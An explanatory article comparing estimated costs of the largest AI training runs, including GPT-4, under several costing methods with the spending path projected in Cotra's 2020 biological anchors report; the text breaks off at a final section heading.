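# What the largest AI training runs of 2023 to 2026 cost, compared with the 2020 biological anchors projection

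## What counts as the cost of a training run

A large AI model contains a vast number of adjustable values called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The largest runs of 2023 to 2026 used tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers rarely publish what these runs cost, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates based on chip counts, run lengths, hourly prices and occasional remarks by executives.

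Those estimates can also be compared with a projection in the biological anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 to predict when enough computation to train a transformative AI system would become affordable. One of the model's inputs is a year-by-year projection of spending on the most expensive single training run, which reaches $1 billion in 2025. The comparison requires a careful definition of "cost", because two estimates of the same run, both made in good faith, can differ by a factor of more than ten.

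### From operations to chip-hours

Training a language model now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

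The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it, each a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives two ways to calculate this total. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter on the forward pass through the network and about 4 on the backward pass, when the algorithm works out its corrections, so the total is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. For 23 models with enough published detail to try both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

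Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting, either for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. With a guess at utilisation, anyone who knows the FLOP total can work back to machine time:

**chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)**

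A chip-hour (or GPU-hour, if the chip is a graphics processor) is one chip in use for one hour, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format makes the chip-hour estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

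Under the formula, reinforcement learning also costs more than its FLOP count suggests. Much of the work in that stage is generating the model's attempts, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, which is some indication of how little outsiders know about it. On a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 9.4 million chip-hours and costs $19 million at 30 percent utilisation. At 10 percent, it takes 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million.

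Most published estimates cover only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI, defines this as the run that directly produced the released version of a model, which excludes the "derisking" runs that developers use to prepare for it. Erben and colleagues recommend the same boundary for European regulation, arguing that discarded experiments advance the field in general more than they add to one model's capabilities. The boundary is sensible for a regulator who wants a proxy for capability, but much less suitable for measuring what a developer spent.

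### One run, four costs

A developer that ran 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 days would use 43.2 million chip-hours. (Erben and colleagues give two to four months as the usual length of a training run for a leading model.) At 40 percent of the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The run is invented, but most of the prices below come from the most detailed public study of training costs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, Epoch AI and Stanford University, 2024). The study applied three costing methods to models from 2015 to 2023 and also estimated what the hardware cost to buy.

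| Measure | What it includes | Who needs it | Invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Value the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity | Someone asking what resources the run used up | $38 million |
| Rental cost | Chip-hours of the final run at a cloud price | Someone who would have to hire the machines | $74 million |
| Development cost | Computation for the final run and the experiments, plus research staff | Someone asking what it takes to produce such a model | $132 million |
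| Cluster capital cost | Full purchase price of the machines | Someone asking who can raise the money to compete | $613 million |

### The amortised cost, step by step

Chips still have value when a training run ends, so the amortised method used by Cottier and colleagues charges the run only for the value the hardware loses during it.

1. **Price the chip inside its server.** The study lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020. The server's other processors, its memory, the links between chips and the manufacturer's markup multiply that by 1.66, to $24,900. (The factor was 1.54 and 1.69 for two other Nvidia chips, and the study uses 1.64 where it has no figure.)
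2. **Add the network between servers.** This takes about 19 percent of a cluster's total cost, which is the same as adding 23 percent to the servers. The chip with its share of everything now stands at about $30,600.
3. **Age it.** The study lets hardware lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which newer chips have offered more computation per dollar. After one year a machine keeps about 72 percent of its price. If the run starts a year after the developer got the chips, each begins at about $22,200.
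4. **Charge for the time used.** The formula is: amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10. The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so a chip loses about 32 percent of its starting value per year of use, or 82 cents an hour here. Over 43.2 million chip-hours that comes to $35.3 million.
5. **Add electricity.** Multiply the chip-hours by the rated power per chip (including its share of the server), the fraction of that power the machines really draw, the data centre's overhead for cooling and distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. The study uses 75 percent for the drawn fraction on Nvidia hardware and an overhead of 1.1 for the largest cloud companies. With 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, both assumptions made for this example, electricity adds $2.3 million.

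The total is $37.6 million, or 87 cents per chip-hour.

Step 4 approximates an exponential decline as a straight line. For a run lasting a full year, this gives a 32 percent loss instead of the exact 28 percent, but for a three-month run the difference is negligible. The cost estimates are also not very sensitive to the depreciation rate. When Cottier and colleagues lowered it to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15 percent on average, and when they raised it to 0.18, the estimates rose by 10 percent. Faster depreciation lowers the chip's value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during the run, so the two effects partly cancel.

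The main uncertainties are the price the developer paid for its chips, which is known to within a factor of two for graphics processors, and the number of chip-hours, which is known to within a factor of three. Cottier and colleagues combine these into a 90 percent range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. An outsider's estimate of $37.6 million for the invented run would therefore have a range of about $11 million to $150 million. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the range widens to between 0.2 and 5 times the central estimate. Google has never sold TPUs, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimate about $5,000 a chip by averaging a guess at the manufacturing cost with the price of comparable Nvidia hardware.

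Rental prices in 2026 suggest that the depreciation step may overstate the cost of a run. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, found that every Nvidia chip it followed rented for 9 to 143 percent more than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. Even the A100, by then six years old, cost more to rent than it had in January. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and rents are not resale prices. Still, if a chip is worth about as much after a run as before it, the formula counts a loss that did not happen. The developer's real cost in such a market is the rent it could have earned on the machines.

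### Why rental estimates come out higher

The rental method needs one line:

**rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

The difficulty is in choosing the hourly price. Cottier and colleagues match each model to the cloud company its developer most likely used, then take the rate for a three-year commitment, even if the run was much shorter. They had asked several providers for quotes and found that large customers can negotiate well below list prices. For BLOOM, an openly published 2022 model that took 1.16 million A100-hours, their method gives $1.99 million, or $1.71 an hour. At that rate, the hypothetical run costs $74 million.

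This is almost exactly twice its amortised cost, and the invented run is typical in that respect: across the models in the study, rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. Cottier and colleagues prefer the lower figures, because leading developers usually own their hardware or have private agreements for it, and so do not pay cloud prices. I

t would be a mistake, though, to read the whole gap as overstatement. The amortised figure leaves out the data centre building, the people who maintain it and the interest on any loan for the hardware, and a cloud company has to recover all of those from its customers. Nor does every leading developer own its machines. OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so for that company a rental figure at a negotiated price is the closer description of what it paid.

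Real spending on two models provides a rough check on these estimates. The whole BLOOM project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised estimate of $0.8 to $0.9 million is closer to this than the rental estimate of $2 million. For OPT-175B, a Meta model of the same year, the training logbook records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million is closer in this case, and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million is 65 percent too low. Two small models are too few to show which method is right, but they make it hard to treat either as a ceiling or a floor.

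The choice matters much less for trends. Costs grew 2.4 times a year on the amortised method and 2.5 times on the rental one.

Rental estimates for recent runs are also hard to interpret unless they state the date and type of contract, because the price of a chip-hour has stopped falling and varies with the terms. SemiAnalysis, a firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing capacity, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. List prices are higher. The cloud company Nebius announced that its price for H100s hired on demand would rise from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At these rates, 43.2 million H100-hours would cost $73 million at $1.70, $102 million at $2.35 and $194 million at $4.50.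 The last figure is the least realistic for a large run, since SemiAnalysis describes AI laboratories locking in huge blocks of capacity for four or five years on privately negotiated terms.

### Buying the cluster

To buy the machines for the hypothetical run, the developer has to spend 20,000 × $30,600, or about $613 million, before training starts. That is 16 times the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs were roughly 10 to 100 times amortised costs for the models they studied. The ratio depends on how long the run lasts and how old the hardware is when training begins.

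The $613 million covers only the hypothetical cluster's computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including electrical equipment, the building, construction labour and land. At the same ratio, the cluster and the data centre to house it would cost about $900 million.

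The capital figure is the right one for estimating how many organisations could attempt such a run. It overstates the cost of a single model, because the same machines will train other models or serve customers for years afterwards. News reports of a multi-billion-dollar "training cluster" and of a training run that cost tens of millions can therefore both be accurate about the same model.

### Experiments and staff

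The three measures so far ignore most of the work that comes before a final run. To include it, Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's computation by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They have some evidence for this factor, though it is patchy. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and about 63 percent of the computation for BLOOM went on smaller versions of the model. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues take the contributors named on a model's paper, estimate the share of their time each spent on the model, and multiply by the length of the project and by typical pay. Median pay is $330,000 a year, including company shares.

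For the invented run, the median factor raises the hardware cost to $77.6 million and the electricity cost to $5 million. If the project took 150 person-years of research and engineering, staff would add $49.5 million, for a total of about $132 million. The total would be $95 million with a factor of 1.2 and $200 million with a factor of 4.

The study applied this method to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study's first version, puts hardware at 47 to 67 percent of development cost, staff at 29 to 49 percent and energy at 2 to 6 percent. The revised paper lowers the top of the hardware range to 64 percent. Much of the staff share is equity, which is hard to value in a young private company. Without equity, the staff share drops to between a fifth and a third.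 The small energy share is compatible with reports of AI's electricity demands, because power can be cheap relative to chips and still be hard to obtain in the quantity a large cluster needs.

More recent evidence suggests that the factor of 2.2 is too low for companies working in 2024 and 2025. Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, so total spending on that computation was between 4 and 10 times the cost of the final runs. At OpenAI's ratio, a company that spent $74 million on rent for the invented run would spend about $770 million a year on computation for research and development.

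The figures don't cover quite the same costs. A company's yearly research budget also pays for models it never releases and for ideas that only prove useful later, whereas Cottier and colleagues tried to isolate the work behind one model. OpenAI's figure is also based on investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from a real rise in experimentation and how much from a wider definition.

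## The spending path projected in 2020

Cotra set out the biological anchors model in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She called a model transformative if its impact would be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she put this in measurable terms, saying the world economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

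The model compares the computation that training would require with the computation someone could buy. The requirement is a probability distribution based on comparisons with biology. At the low end is about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on what a human brain computes between birth and the age of 32, and at the high end about 10⁴¹ FLOP, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year. The other side of the comparison is a single number for each year:

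**affordable FLOP = FLOP per dollar × dollars someone will spend on one run**

The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that number. The forecast uses spending on the most expensive single run rather than the industry's total, because ten companies that each had a tenth of the necessary computation could not train such a model separately. With Cotra's preferred inputs, the chance is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report.

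If the spending figure were ten times too high, these dates would be too early by only about two and a half years. This estimate assumes that spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half years, all of which are close to Cotra's assumptions. At those rates, the ratio of affordable computation to required computation doubles 1.3 times a year, and a tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings.

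### What the figure includes

Cotra's figure, like the amortised and rental estimates of Cottier and colleagues, covers only the computation for the final training run. The rental estimates are the closer match, because Cotra priced computation at about $1 an hour, the rent of an Nvidia V100, the chip before the A100. She later wrote that large companies pay a third to a half of that. A company's accounts could therefore show a lower cost than Cotra's method would give for the same run.

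The figure also includes models unknown outside the company that trained them. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra explaining that a run is normally finished well before it is published, and that her forecasts concern the date of completion. (XPT was a forecasting tournament held in 2022, and the post compares its results with the inputs to Cotra's model.) A model trained in 2022 and released in 2023 should therefore be compared with the projection for 2022. Including secret runs also makes it hard to show that the projection was too high, because an unknown run might have reached the projected amount even if every known run that year cost less.

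All the amounts are in 2020 dollars, so they would be larger in 2025 or 2026 dollars. If prices had risen by a quarter since 2020, for example, Cotra's $1 billion would become $1.25 billion.

### From AlphaStar to $1 billion

The projection starts from AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra estimated that its final training run used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, more than any other run in a published paper at the time. She guessed that the largest run for an unreleased or proprietary model, such as a language model behind Google Translate, had probably cost $2 million to $8 million.

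Cotra expected spending to rise quickly from there. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she called it "quite likely" that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She projected $1 billion for 2025, with $300 million as a conservative alternative.

Her main argument for the $1 billion was the recent trend. To reach it, spending would have to double about every six months, which she thought consistent with how fast the largest runs had been growing. Part of the evidence was a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, which found that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling in less than four months. Epoch AI later judged that trend too steep and found signs that it was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Hadshar cites a later analysis, with more data, which found that computation was doubling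 about every six months.

When computation doubles every six months, though, spending doubles less often, because a dollar buys more computation each year. If spending doubles twice a year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, computation doubles 2.4 times a year, or once every five months. Cotra's $1 billion therefore required computation to grow more slowly than OpenAI's trend but somewhat faster than the corrected one.

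Cotra also argued that companies such as Google could afford a $1 billion run. This seems right, since Alphabet, Google's parent, held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and the run would have taken about 1 percent of it. It is less clear that a company would choose to spend that much on one model. Cotra argued that excitement about deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would lead several companies to do runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if the results were only promising research and modest commercial value. That argument alone supports the conservative figure of $300 million better than it supports $1 billion, and the case for the higher figure rests mostly on the trend.

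### From $1 billion to the ceiling

The model's calculation starts in 2025, because Cotra expected spending to scale up quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. For the later years, she worked backwards from what a company might be able to spend in 2040, assuming it had already spent $1 billion on a training run and had a realistic prospect of training a transformative model.

1. **Cash.** At the end of 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. Any of them could put tens of billions into a sufficiently attractive project fairly quickly.
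2. **Borrowing.** The stock-market value of these companies was about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought that such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value for a project of this kind, which adds $100 billion to $500 billion.
3. **Growth.** If AI kept improving, the companies would grow as a share of the economy and could borrow more. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a whole project by about 2040.
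4. **The share for the final run.** Cotra guessed that the whole project, including staff, data and experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times its final run. That leaves about $100 billion for the run.

The last step has held up reasonably well. By Denain and Wu's figures, three developers spent 4 to 10 times as much on research computation as on final runs, which is within Cotra's range even before salaries are counted. But a $100 billion run means a $200 billion project at a ratio of 2 and a $1 trillion project at a ratio of 10, and only the lower part of that range fits comfortably with "hundreds of billions".

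Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is a 100-fold increase in 15 years, which Cotra described as a doubling time of about two years.

Spending cannot double every two years indefinitely, so the model also caps it at 1 percent of the yearly GDP of the largest national economy, which Cotra assumed would grow by 3 percent a year. She based this cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. Since transformative AI would be worth more than either, she allowed 1 percent of GDP a year for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that leaves 1 percent of one year's GDP for the run.

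The ceiling does not affect projected spending in the years examined here. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the ceiling began at roughly $210 billion, and with 3 percent growth it would be about $250 billion in 2026. Spending that doubled every two years from $1 billion would not reach it until about 2042.

### Two years or two and a half

Accounts of the model differ on how fast spending grows after 2025. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of two years. Hadshar also reports that Cotra's reasoning about 2040 leads to two years, but lists the model's input as 2.5 years. Hadshar notes that Cotra reviewed the post and agreed to treating 2.5 years as the doubling time from 2025 onwards.

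A 100-fold increase over 15 years is 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Spending in 2040 would be $181 billion if it doubled every two years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years, so neither version exactly reproduces Cotra's round figure of $100 billion.

The choice of doubling time hardly affects the projection for 2026. One year after spending reaches $1 billion, a two-year doubling time gives $1.41 billion and a 2.5-year doubling time gives $1.32 billion. This 7 percent difference is small because the cost estimates being compared with the projection can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

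### Filling in the years before 2025

The model gives no projected spending figures for 2022 and 2023, which are needed for a comparison with GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. Cotra's remarks about the years before 2025 can be used to reconstruct those figures in at least two ways.

One way to reconstruct the path is to draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale from Cotra's $80 million at the end of 2021 to her $1 billion in 2025, so that spending grows by the same percentage each year. Cotra gave no month for the $1 billion, so the table below places it in the middle of 2025, which makes spending grow by a factor of 2.06 a year. The other way is to take her remark about six-month doublings literally. Starting from AlphaStar's $1 million in early 2020, ten doublings lead to $1.02 billion in early 2025.

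| Middle of | Line from $80 million at the end of 2021 | Six-month doubling from $1 million in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $115 million | $32 million |
| 2023 | $240 million | $130 million |
| 2024 | $490 million | $510 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2026 | $1.3–1.4 billion | $1.3–1.4 billion |

(The six-month doubling arrives at $1 billion slightly early, in January 2025. Both columns use the model's own figure for 2025 and its slower growth after that.)

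The columns agree from 2024 onwards but differ by a factor of 3.6 in 2022, apparently because one starts from a released run and the other from unreleased runs. Four doublings from $1 million give $16 million at the end of 2021, while Cotra's figure for that date is $80 million, five times as much. That is well within her estimate that unreleased runs already exceeded AlphaStar by a factor of two to eight. If spending starts at $5 million in early 2020 and doubles every six months, it reaches $20 million at the end of 2020 and $80 million at the end of 2021, exactly matching her two milestones.

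If the same doubling continued, spending would reach $1 billion in the autumn of 2023. Cotra's three statements (the milestones, the six-month doubling and $1 billion in 2025) therefore don't fit on a single curve. One can keep the six-month doubling by starting from the published record instead of the milestones, or keep the milestones and slow growth after 2021 to a doubling every eleven and a half months.

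The line is the better choice for the main comparison. Cotra said her forecasts covered completed runs, released or not, and the milestones are her only dated figures between 2020 and 2025. Growth along the line also slows in stages, from doubling every six months to doubling every year and then about every two years. In the other reconstruction, growth drops directly from quadrupling every year to 30 or 40 percent a year. The six-month column is still useful as a low case for 2022 and 2023, particularly since all the available cost estimates are for publicly known models.

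The line is uncertain at both ends. The $80 million was a minimum ("at least"), so her central expectation for 2021 may have been higher. The $1 billion is dated to 2025 without a month. Placing it at the start of the year raises the mid-2024 figure from $490 million to $660 million, and placing it at the end lowers the figure to $390 million. A line to the conservative $300 million would pass through about $97 million in mid-2022, $140 million in mid-2023 and $205 million in mid-2024. The conservative and central cases are therefore nearly the same for 2022, so an estimate of GPT-4's cost will be little help in telling which was right.

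The table also shows that a single growth rate doesn't describe the whole projection. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares spending forecasts by their yearly multiples. Doubling every two years is a yearly multiple of 1.4, which describes the projection after 2025 well enough. Before 2025, when most of the runs with usable cost estimates took place, the multiple was 2 on the line and 4 on the six-month doubling.

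### The 2022 remark

Cotra revisited the forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. A fall in the stock market had hit technology companies hard, and she wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. A year later, Hadshar still gave $1 billion as Cotra's forecast for 2025.

In the same update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The two changes are compatible because she had revised other inputs by much more. For example, she now thought her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. With that correction, $300 million would buy almost three times the computation she had originally expected from $1 billion.

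## The cost of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022, the month of Cotra's update, and released it in March 2023. The August date comes from the system card (an account of the model's risks) in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Nvidia's H100 chip did not come out until September 2022, so the training run almost certainly used older chips, and its cost depends on prices from 2022 or earlier.

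### Where the numbers come from

OpenAI has disclosed very little else. In the technical report, it declined to give the model's size, hardware or training computation, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It did say that it predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from experimental models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. Even a hundred runs of the larger size would have needed only a tenth of the final run's computation, but OpenAI may have run much bigger experiments that it did not mention.

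The only cost figure from inside OpenAI is a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman. When asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) later wrote that he had "vaguely pegged" the cost, which is fair because he could have meant the final run alone or everything OpenAI spent on the model.

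The chip count and run length come from a leak. In July 2023, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave SemiAnalysis's subscribers a detailed account of the model, gathered "from many sources". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported that the details were circulating on Twitter by the next day. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces them, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation, for a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

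These figures are consistent with each other. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 25,000 chips could perform 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The leaked total is 35 percent of that, or 32 percent of what the chips could perform in 100 days.

The model's size implies a similar total. The leak describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Each token uses two of the 16 "experts", which have about 111 billion parameters each, for a total of 222 billion. With 13 trillion training tokens, the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result would be 2.15 × 10²⁵ if the layers that every token uses had 54 billion parameters. Together with the 16 experts, those layers would bring the whole model to 1.83 trillion parameters, close to the leaked figure of about 1.8 trillion.

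This only tests whether the figures are consistent, and only weakly, because anyone who had some of them could have calculated the others. A clearly independent second source is also hard to find. George Hotz, the founder of the driving-software company Comma.ai, had already claimed in June 2023 that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters, nearly the same total. Soumith Chintala, another AI expert, replied that he might have heard the same thing and that such information gets "passed around". Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and duration, and labels this "low-precision". Since OpenAI published neither input, that estimate must also depend on outside reports.

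Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *A Really Big Computer*, also disagrees with the leak on the total computation. He gave the same 25,000 A100s and about 90 days, but a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require 49 percent utilisation. The difference does not affect the cost of the run, because a chip costs the same to hire whether it is busy or idle, but it would change how much computation OpenAI got for its money.

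### Rebuilding the rental estimate

In the middle of the leaked range, the run used

**25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million chip-hours**

The leak gives a price of about $1 an hour for these and a total of $63 million. At exactly $1 an hour, 90 to 100 days would cost $54 million to $60 million, so the price used for the total was probably a little over $1.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a higher figure of $78,352,034. The figure is the product of a multiplication, and at most its first digit is meaningful. It is also a rental estimate, based on the cloud price for a customer who commits to three years, adjusted for inflation. If the run took 57 million chip-hours, the estimate works out to $1.37 per chip-hour.

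The Stanford method uses the price on a date calculated by subtracting the length of training, plus two months, from the model's publication date. For GPT-4, that date is about October 2022, roughly two months after training ended. The error is probably harmless, because Cottier and colleagues, who used the same procedure for their rental estimates, found that the available prices changed little over time.

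Other prices are defensible. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) used about $1.50 per A100-hour for large clusters. The leak's $1 came from the same firm six months later. The method of Cottier and colleagues gives $1.71 for BLOOM, which was trained on the same type of chip in the same year as GPT-4.

The table starts from the Stanford figure and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
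|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 chips, 95 days, $1.37 an hour | 57 million | $78 million |
| Length of run | 90 to 100 days | 54–60 million | $74–82 million |
| Number of chips | 20,000 to 30,000 | 46–68 million | $62–94 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.00 to $1.71 | 57 million | $57–97 million |

The formula multiplies the three inputs, so a 10 percent error in any of them changes the cost by 10 percent, but some inputs could plausibly be further off than others. The price has the widest range, with the highest figure 1.7 times the lowest, and all the figures come from people trying to estimate the same kind of cost. Hotz and the leak both give 25,000 chips, so the range for that input is only an assumption for this test. The run costs $43 million with all three inputs at their lowest and $123 million with all three at their highest.

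The hourly price matters most only if the leak is roughly right. Someone who accepted 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP but distrusted the chip count and the run length would have to guess the utilisation. The usual range of 20 to 60 percent gives 96 million to 32 million chip-hours, which at $1.37 an hour cost $131 million to $44 million, a factor of three.

Combining inputs from different accounts can also distort the cost estimate. Hotz's total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the leak's utilisation of about 34 percent, would take 79 million chip-hours and cost $108 million. Hotz's own figures for chips and days give 54 million chip-hours, which would cost $74 million at the same price. The $34 million difference comes entirely from pairing Hotz's FLOP total with the leak's utilisation.

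### From $40 million to $800 million

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run had an amortised cost of $40 million, including electricity, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, twenty times as much. Both estimates come from applying their method to the leaked chip count and run length.

1. **Purchase price.** An A100 with its share of the server and network costs about $30,600, so 25,000 of them cost $766 million.
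2. **Value when training began.** The method assumes that a buyer could get A100s from August 2020, three months after they went on the market. A 95-day run that ended in August 2022 began in May, about 1.75 years later. By then each chip had kept 57 percent of its price, or $17,400.
3. **Loss during the run.** In 95 days, a chip loses 8.4 percent of that value, or about $1,460. For 25,000 chips the loss is $36.5 million.
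4. **Electricity.** As in the invented run, each chip draws 75 percent of its rated 0.8 kilowatts, the data centre's overhead adds a tenth, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. Over 57 million chip-hours, that comes to $3 million.

The loss in value and the electricity together come to $39.5 million. The run used up only about 5 percent of what the machines had cost, because it was short and the machines were no longer new. Estimates of $40 million and $800 million can therefore be based on the same chips, dates and prices, with the first counting what the run used up and the second counting the full purchase price. The tenfold gap between the Stanford figure and the purchase price has the same explanation. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman led the work behind all three numbers.

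| Amount | What it measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Amortised hardware and electricity, final run | Cottier and colleagues |
| $63 million | Rent at about $1 per chip-hour, final run | The leak, in *GPT-4 Tokens* |
| $78 million | Rent at a three-year commitment price, final run | Stanford HAI |
| $90 million | Amortised hardware for the final run and experiments | Cottier and colleagues |
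| More than $100 million | Unspecified | Sam Altman |
| $800 million | Purchase price of the hardware | Cottier and colleagues |

There is a reasonable case for counting the whole purchase price, because it is a good measure of what someone had to risk to train GPT-4. The low hourly rates are for customers who commit for years, so nobody could have rented 25,000 A100s for only 95 days at $1.37 an hour each. A three-year commitment for that many chips at that rate comes to about $900 million, which is more than the machines cost to buy. The amortised method also depends on the hardware still being valuable after the run, and that depends partly on how well the run goes. If large language models had turned out to be unprofitable, demand for used A100s would have been weak.

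The purchase price of the hardware is much too high as a measure of what GPT-4 cost, since the same chips were available for other work before May 2022 and after August. OpenAI probably didn't pay that price either. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024. If the arrangement was the same in 2022, Microsoft bought the machines and OpenAI paid to use them.

Some of the spread comes from disagreements about facts rather than definitions. Cottier and colleagues' cost factors imply that chips account for about half the price of a cluster. If the share were 70 percent, which is also plausible, the same 25,000 chips would put the total at about $540 million. They also use the A100's 2020 price of $15,000, and the $12,500 they list for 2022 would reduce their estimate to about $640 million. Microsoft's invoices would settle these disagreements, but they change the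 answer by less than a factor of two.

### What Altman may have meant

If Altman was talking about rent for the final run, OpenAI paid more than $1.75 per chip-hour for 57 million chip-hours. That price is possible, since it is only slightly above the rate for BLOOM, but it seems high for such a large customer.

A broader meaning that covers GPT-4's whole development fits more easily. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of that development, including experiments, at $90 million. If hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of all spending, as they estimate, the total with staff and electricity would be roughly $140 million to $190 million. Multiplying the Stanford rental figure by the study's median factor of 2.2, to include experiments, gives about $170 million.

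OpenAI's 2022 budget could have covered any of these amounts. Leaked projections for that year show $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. A $78 million final run would be 19 percent of the computing and data figure, within the range of 10 to 23 percent that Denain and Wu later found for final runs at three developers. With this budget, OpenAI is very unlikely to have paid $800 million for GPT-4's hardware in 2022.

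Altman's remark doesn't refute any of the estimates for the final run, and averaging it with them would be a mistake. But if he was right, the lower estimates of $40 million and $63 million are too low for OpenAI's total spending on GPT-4, though they are commonly used that way.

### What is uncertain within each measure

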